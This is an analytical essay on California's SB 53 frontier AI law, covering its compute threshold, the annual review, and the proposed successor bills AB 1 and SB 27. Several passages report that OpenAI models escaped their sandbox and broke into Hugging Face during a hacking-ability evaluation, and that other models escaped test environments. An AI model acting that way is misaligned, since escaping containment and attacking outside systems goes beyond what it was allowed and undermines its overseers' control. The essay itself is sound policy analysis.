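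In August OpenAI went further and asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). By then its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because it caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm and happened during a safety evaluation. A lower compute threshold would have made no difference, because SB 53 already covered OpenAI but its definition of an incident did not include this attack.

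It is harder to tell whether other companies consider themselves covered. Publishing a safety framework isn't proof, because several companies had published frameworks or commitments before the law required any. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Those promises don't establish which of the companies had passed 10^26.

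A company that has published no framework may be below the compute threshold, excused by its revenue, or breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which, as was the case with New York's hiring law. A lack of disclosed incidents is similarly ambiguous. As of July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. KQED notes that this doesn't mean it never happened at Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI or the Chinese developers.

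In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In its first year, the law has largely depended on these. On 29 September 2026 the state subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

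California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so the complaint could still rely on SB 53, but the state did not present the case as a test of the new law. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the accusation is right, the state had trouble getting information, even with subpoenas, from a company that openly accepts the law. A developer that has quietly passed 10^26 and published nothing would be much harder to find.

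## How is the threshold to be kept up to date?

Bommasani and colleagues hedge most of their advice on thresholds but are firm about updating them. They write that lawmakers "should ensure that mechanisms exist" to revise the numbers and "to change the metrics altogether", whatever measures they choose, because AI and its place in society are changing fast.

Changing the number in a threshold is much easier than changing what it measures. Moving a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations does not change how operations are counted, and every developer can immediately see what the change means. Replacing compute with a test of hacking ability would require a trusted test, someone to run it and a decision about which score is too high. A legislature might therefore want to revise the number every year but the measure only rarely.

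Bommasani and colleagues don't say who should make these changes, but their chapter on incident reporting includes two possible models. They suggest that lawmakers could let agencies widen the criteria for what companies must report. They also mention that the Legislature has amended California's data breach law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared.

### From regulation to advice

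California had considered yearly updates before the working group existed. In 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed letting a new state division redefine "covered model" from 2027. A later version gave the task to the Government Operations Agency, which would have issued regulations by 1 January 2027 and every year after, subject to approval by the Board of Frontier Models.

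SB 53 kept the date and the annual schedule but changed who was in charge. Under the version of 8 July 2025, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, the threshold of 10^26 operations defined a "large developer" only until the end of 2026. After that, the Attorney General's regulations would have defined the term, though the threshold would have stayed in force if he had issued none. He could therefore have raised the threshold or replaced compute with another measure without a new statute.

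The definition had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier, so the Attorney General could not extend it to poorer developers or those far behind. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* said that his authority to change the definition would let the law evolve with the technology, but would also give him "a ton of power" over developers.

The September amendments removed this power, a change the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed among those made to address opponents' concerns. Under section 22757.14 of the enacted law, reproduced by AGORA, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027 and every year after, then tell the Legislature whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer or a large frontier developer. The department can recommend legislation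 on scope but cannot make its own rules, as MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* noted.

The Future of Privacy Forum writes that this arrangement still "offers definitional adaptability". That is generous, because the Legislature could always amend its own law, and it does not have to vote on the department's advice. The arrangement does add a yearly review, which makes it harder for legislators to forget about the threshold.

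### Which way the number would move

The department may recommend changes to whole definitions, so it could propose a measure other than compute. Its review formally covers both parts of what Bommasani and colleagues asked for. But SB 53 specifies what each definition should cover. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources.

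These targets tell the department to follow the leading developers rather than a fixed level of ability, so the number should rise as their training runs grow. Suppose that 10^26 operations matched the frontier when the law passed in September 2025, and that the largest runs grow fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates. By January 2027 the matching threshold would be:

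10^26 × 5^(15/12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^26

At that level, Grok-3 and Grok 4 would no longer count as frontier models, according to public estimates of their compute. Raising the threshold would thus keep old models from staying under the law indefinitely. It would also put the threshold further above the compute used by small, efficient models that might be dangerous. The Legislature named such models as a possible future problem in its findings.

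### What the department must weigh

SB 53 lists five factors for the department to consider. Three of them closely resemble the practical tests that Bommasani and colleagues recommended.

| Report's practical test | Factor in the July 2025 bill | Change in the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Determination time | Whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it | Applies to both levels of developer |
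| Measurability | How complex it is to determine who is covered | Also mentions models |
| External verifiability | Whether others can verify who is covered | Also mentions models |
| None | Similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules | Adds a duty to align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes |
| None | Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government | None |

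The statute matches Bommasani and colleagues' criteria least closely on measurability. They were concerned with whether people agree on how to measure something, while the statute's criterion is simplicity. Counting operations is simple in principle, but developers can still disagree about how to treat synthetic data.

The timing suggests that the working group influenced these factors. The March 2025 version of the bill did not include them. The July expansion added them three weeks after the final report, and Senator Scott Wiener said at the time that the new provisions drew on the working group's recommendations. The bill and the report also both use the term "external verifiability". But the influence may have been indirect, because Heim and Koessler used the term in a 2024 paper that the working group cited.

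None of the five factors concerns how closely a measure tracks risk. The department can still consider this, because it has to assess evidence relevant to the law's purposes. But the factors favour compute, which a developer can estimate early, over capability tests. The statute calls for early and simple determinations only "if possible", so the department could recommend a capability test, but it would have to explain why a slower and more complicated measure was justified.

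### Speed against democratic control

The case for letting an agency change the threshold is mainly about speed. The Department of Technology stopped accepting public input on 1 June 2026. If the Legislature acted on the first recommendations in 2027, on the same calendar as SB 53, a new definition would take effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after submissions closed. Over that time, at Tadepalli's rate of efficiency gains, the compute needed to match a model that took 10^26 operations would fall to:

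10^26 × 2^(−19/9) ≈ 2.3 × 10^25

Regulations also take time because agencies normally have to invite public comment, but an agency doesn't have to wait for a legislative session or win a majority vote.

Expertise is a weaker argument for the Attorney General's version. His office enforces the law and has no special knowledge of how companies train models. The Department of Technology is not an obvious choice either, because its established role is to approve and oversee the state's own information technology projects. Either body would have to rely heavily on outsiders.

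On the other hand, deciding whom a law covers is a political choice as well as a technical one. It determines which companies must publish safety frameworks and which can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek those penalties, and under the July bill he would also have decided which companies the law covered. This dual role is a reasonable objection to giving him the power, but the objection would not apply to an independent technical agency.

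The Legislature kept control over SB 53's scope but delegated other matters. For example, the law lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt regulations that accept certain federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's, provided the federal rules are at least as strict.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that SB 53 "lacks updateability" when arguing against it as a model for federal law. ARI accepted that California could probably amend the statute, because the state passes hundreds of substantive bills a year. Congress can take years to change a law even when most members agree, so ARI wanted any federal version to let an agency adjust which models and developers it covers. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a federal copy of SB 53 than to SB 53 itself.

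The European Union can update its compute threshold faster. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points out that the European Commission can amend it by delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. The EU AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Yet the threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026. An agency that can change a threshold may leave it alone, either because the number still works or because changing it would be controversial.

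A legislature could also let an agency move the number within a fixed range, for instance between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, and keep the choice of measure for itself. Routine adjustments would then be quick, while elected members would still decide what kind of risk the law is meant to address. Neither version of SB 53 did this. The July bill let the Attorney General change both the number and the measure, while the enacted law doesn't let the department change either.

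### The first review

On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments on each of the three definitions and promised information sessions on how to submit them. It told people not to include confidential or proprietary information and said it might publish responses with the senders' names. These rules make the process more open, but they also discourage developers from disclosing unpublished compute totals in their comments, which would be among the most useful evidence for setting a new threshold.

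Submissions also closed more than a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so nobody could comment on the break-in through the form. The department can still take later events into account in its own assessment.

The state's register of agency reports lists the first recommendations as due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026 the entry, *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing. It lists a deadline every January until 2039 but no end date for the duty.

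### What changed in November 2026

While the department worked on its advice, other proposals for California's rules appeared. On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, the study led by Singer. Its summary lists which companies the rules should cover among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks "for years to come", but gives no new number for the threshold.

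The summary describes this as a choice to be made when implementation starts, but the agencies implementing SB 53 have little power to make it. They can't change the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, though they can interpret unclear parts of the definitions, such as how to count compute when one company builds its model on another's.

Eight days later the state released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California, it recommends baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would remove the threshold for those standards and apply them to a startup with a small specialised model as well as to OpenAI. The Governor's announcement also mentions independent oversight for "powerful AI models", which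 suggests that the heavier duties would apply to a narrower group, but it gives no figure for compute, revenue or anything else that would define that group.

Removing the threshold would close the gap for small and specialised models. But the standards themselves would then have to follow the principle of proportionality, with which Bommasani and colleagues begin. A duty to keep basic records might suit every company, while repeated outside testing could cost a small company more than its product is worth.

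### AB 1 and the return to 10^25

Later bills kept thresholds. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that analysed SB 53, introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026, less than four weeks before the department's advice was due. AB 1 would rewrite SB 53 and change both parts of its trigger.

The bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz's detailed reading of it, *RTFB* (2026). The EU AI Act uses the same figure. The bill would also replace the revenue test with a spending test. Its strongest requirements would apply only to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

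The table applies both triggers to five invented developers. "Full" means the heavier set of duties under each text, and "basic" means the lighter set. The duties in AB 1 are stricter at both levels.

| Largest model | Yearly revenue | Yearly spending on frontier AI research | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | $3 billion | $1 billion | Full | Full |
| 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | $250 million | Basic | Full |
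| 5 × 10^25 | $3 billion | $500 million | None | Full |
| 5 × 10^25 | $50 million | $60 million | None | Basic |
| 3 × 10^24 | $3 billion | $150 million | None | None |

The second developer has rich investors and few sales. SB 53 would not impose the heavier duties on it, however dangerous its model is, but AB 1 would. At 10^18 operations per dollar, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations costs $200 million, so a company that completed one within a year would almost certainly meet the spending test as well. A run of 10^25 costs only $10 million, and the spending test would mainly separate developers whose largest models fall between 10^25 and 10^26.

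The third developer resembles Meta in mid-2025. The fifth has a model trained with about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. AB 1 would still not cover it, and neither does the European threshold.

Spending on frontier AI research fits the advice of Bommasani and colleagues better than revenue does, because such spending is specific to the industry. A developer can also estimate it from its budget before the year begins.

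The weakness is that spending on frontier AI research is hard to verify. Companies already report revenue to investors and tax authorities, but nobody outside a company routinely checks how much of its research concerns frontier AI. A developer whose engineers work on both a frontier model and ordinary products would have to divide their salaries between the two, and could choose a division that keeps its reported frontier spending below $100 million. AB 1 would need clear accounting rules, or an authority that can inspect the accounts, to stop companies from deciding for themselves whether the law covers them.

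AB 1's lower compute threshold also fits poorly with SB 53's instruction to keep the definition at the frontier. Leading models had already passed 10^25 operations by 2024, so AB 1 would include many that are well behind today's best. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that by the end of 2028 about twice as many models will be above 10^25 as above 10^26. The lower threshold works better as a first filter than as a trigger for costly duties, which is presumably why AB 1 reserves the strongest duties for companies with large research budgets. That budget test still measures a company's resources rather than how dangerous its model is.

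### SB 27 and a threshold by rank

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day as AB 1. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes it as a bill for large frontier developers. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it targets the five fastest-moving laboratories. Both descriptions could be right if the bill covers large developers but applies its strictest rules to only five of them.

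Unlike a fixed number of operations, a threshold that selected the five fastest companies would update itself. A company that overtook another would take its place, and nobody would have to amend the law as training runs grew. Hooker proposed a similar relative threshold for models in 2024, and this one would share its drawbacks. It would cover five companies regardless of how many were dangerous. No company could be sure of its rank in advance, so the threshold would do poorly on early determination, one of the factors that SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to consider. Someone would also have to define how to measure speed.

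SB 27 also contains compute limits, which would restrict how much computing power a covered company may devote to building more capable systems. Unlike the thresholds discussed so far, these limits would not affect which companies the bill covers. The Office of Emergency Services could adjust them every quarter, but to impose one it would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. This is still a striking change from September 2025, when the Legislature would not let any state body move the number that determines who must publish a safety framework.

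Neither bill is law, and their definitions may change as much as SB 53's did. But the bills' introduction supports ARI's view that California can revisit its rules quickly. Legislators proposed a lower compute threshold and a new test of size within 15 months of passing SB 53, without waiting for the department's first report. Major incidents may also prompt changes more than the yearly review does, since Bauer-Kahan presented AB 1 as a response to uncertainty over whether developers had to report the past year's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack.

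### The same number in New York and Illinois

California's choice also affects other states. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Maldonado writes that Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, use the same threshold.

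New York's RAISE Act originally combined a similar compute threshold with a minimum computing cost of $100 million, and it also covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced this trigger with California's wording, which gave developers one definition for both states but removed New York's explicit coverage of distilled models. New York might have kept that coverage if California had counted distilled models in 2025.

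New York gave more power to an agency than California did. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. But that general power doesn't necessarily include changing a number in the statute, so the compute threshold may be as fixed there as in California.

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states' laws, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument for letting companies write their own safety frameworks, which they can revise without new legislation. It doesn't support the compute trigger, since 10^26 operations is itself a detailed rule that can become outdated as the technology changes.

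Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a "dynamic definition" based on dangerous capabilities, with a process for regular updates. A single national definition would spare companies from following several thresholds, and one based on capabilities could track risk more closely than compute does. But it would depend on capability tests, whose reliability is doubtful and whose results come late.

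A federal law could also weaken the case for AB 1. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition adopted in federal law, as far as the purposes of California's law allow. If Congress enacted the House draft's threshold of 10^26 while that instruction remained in force, the department would have a reason to advise against a state threshold of 10^25. The Legislature could still choose the lower figure unless federal law prevented it.
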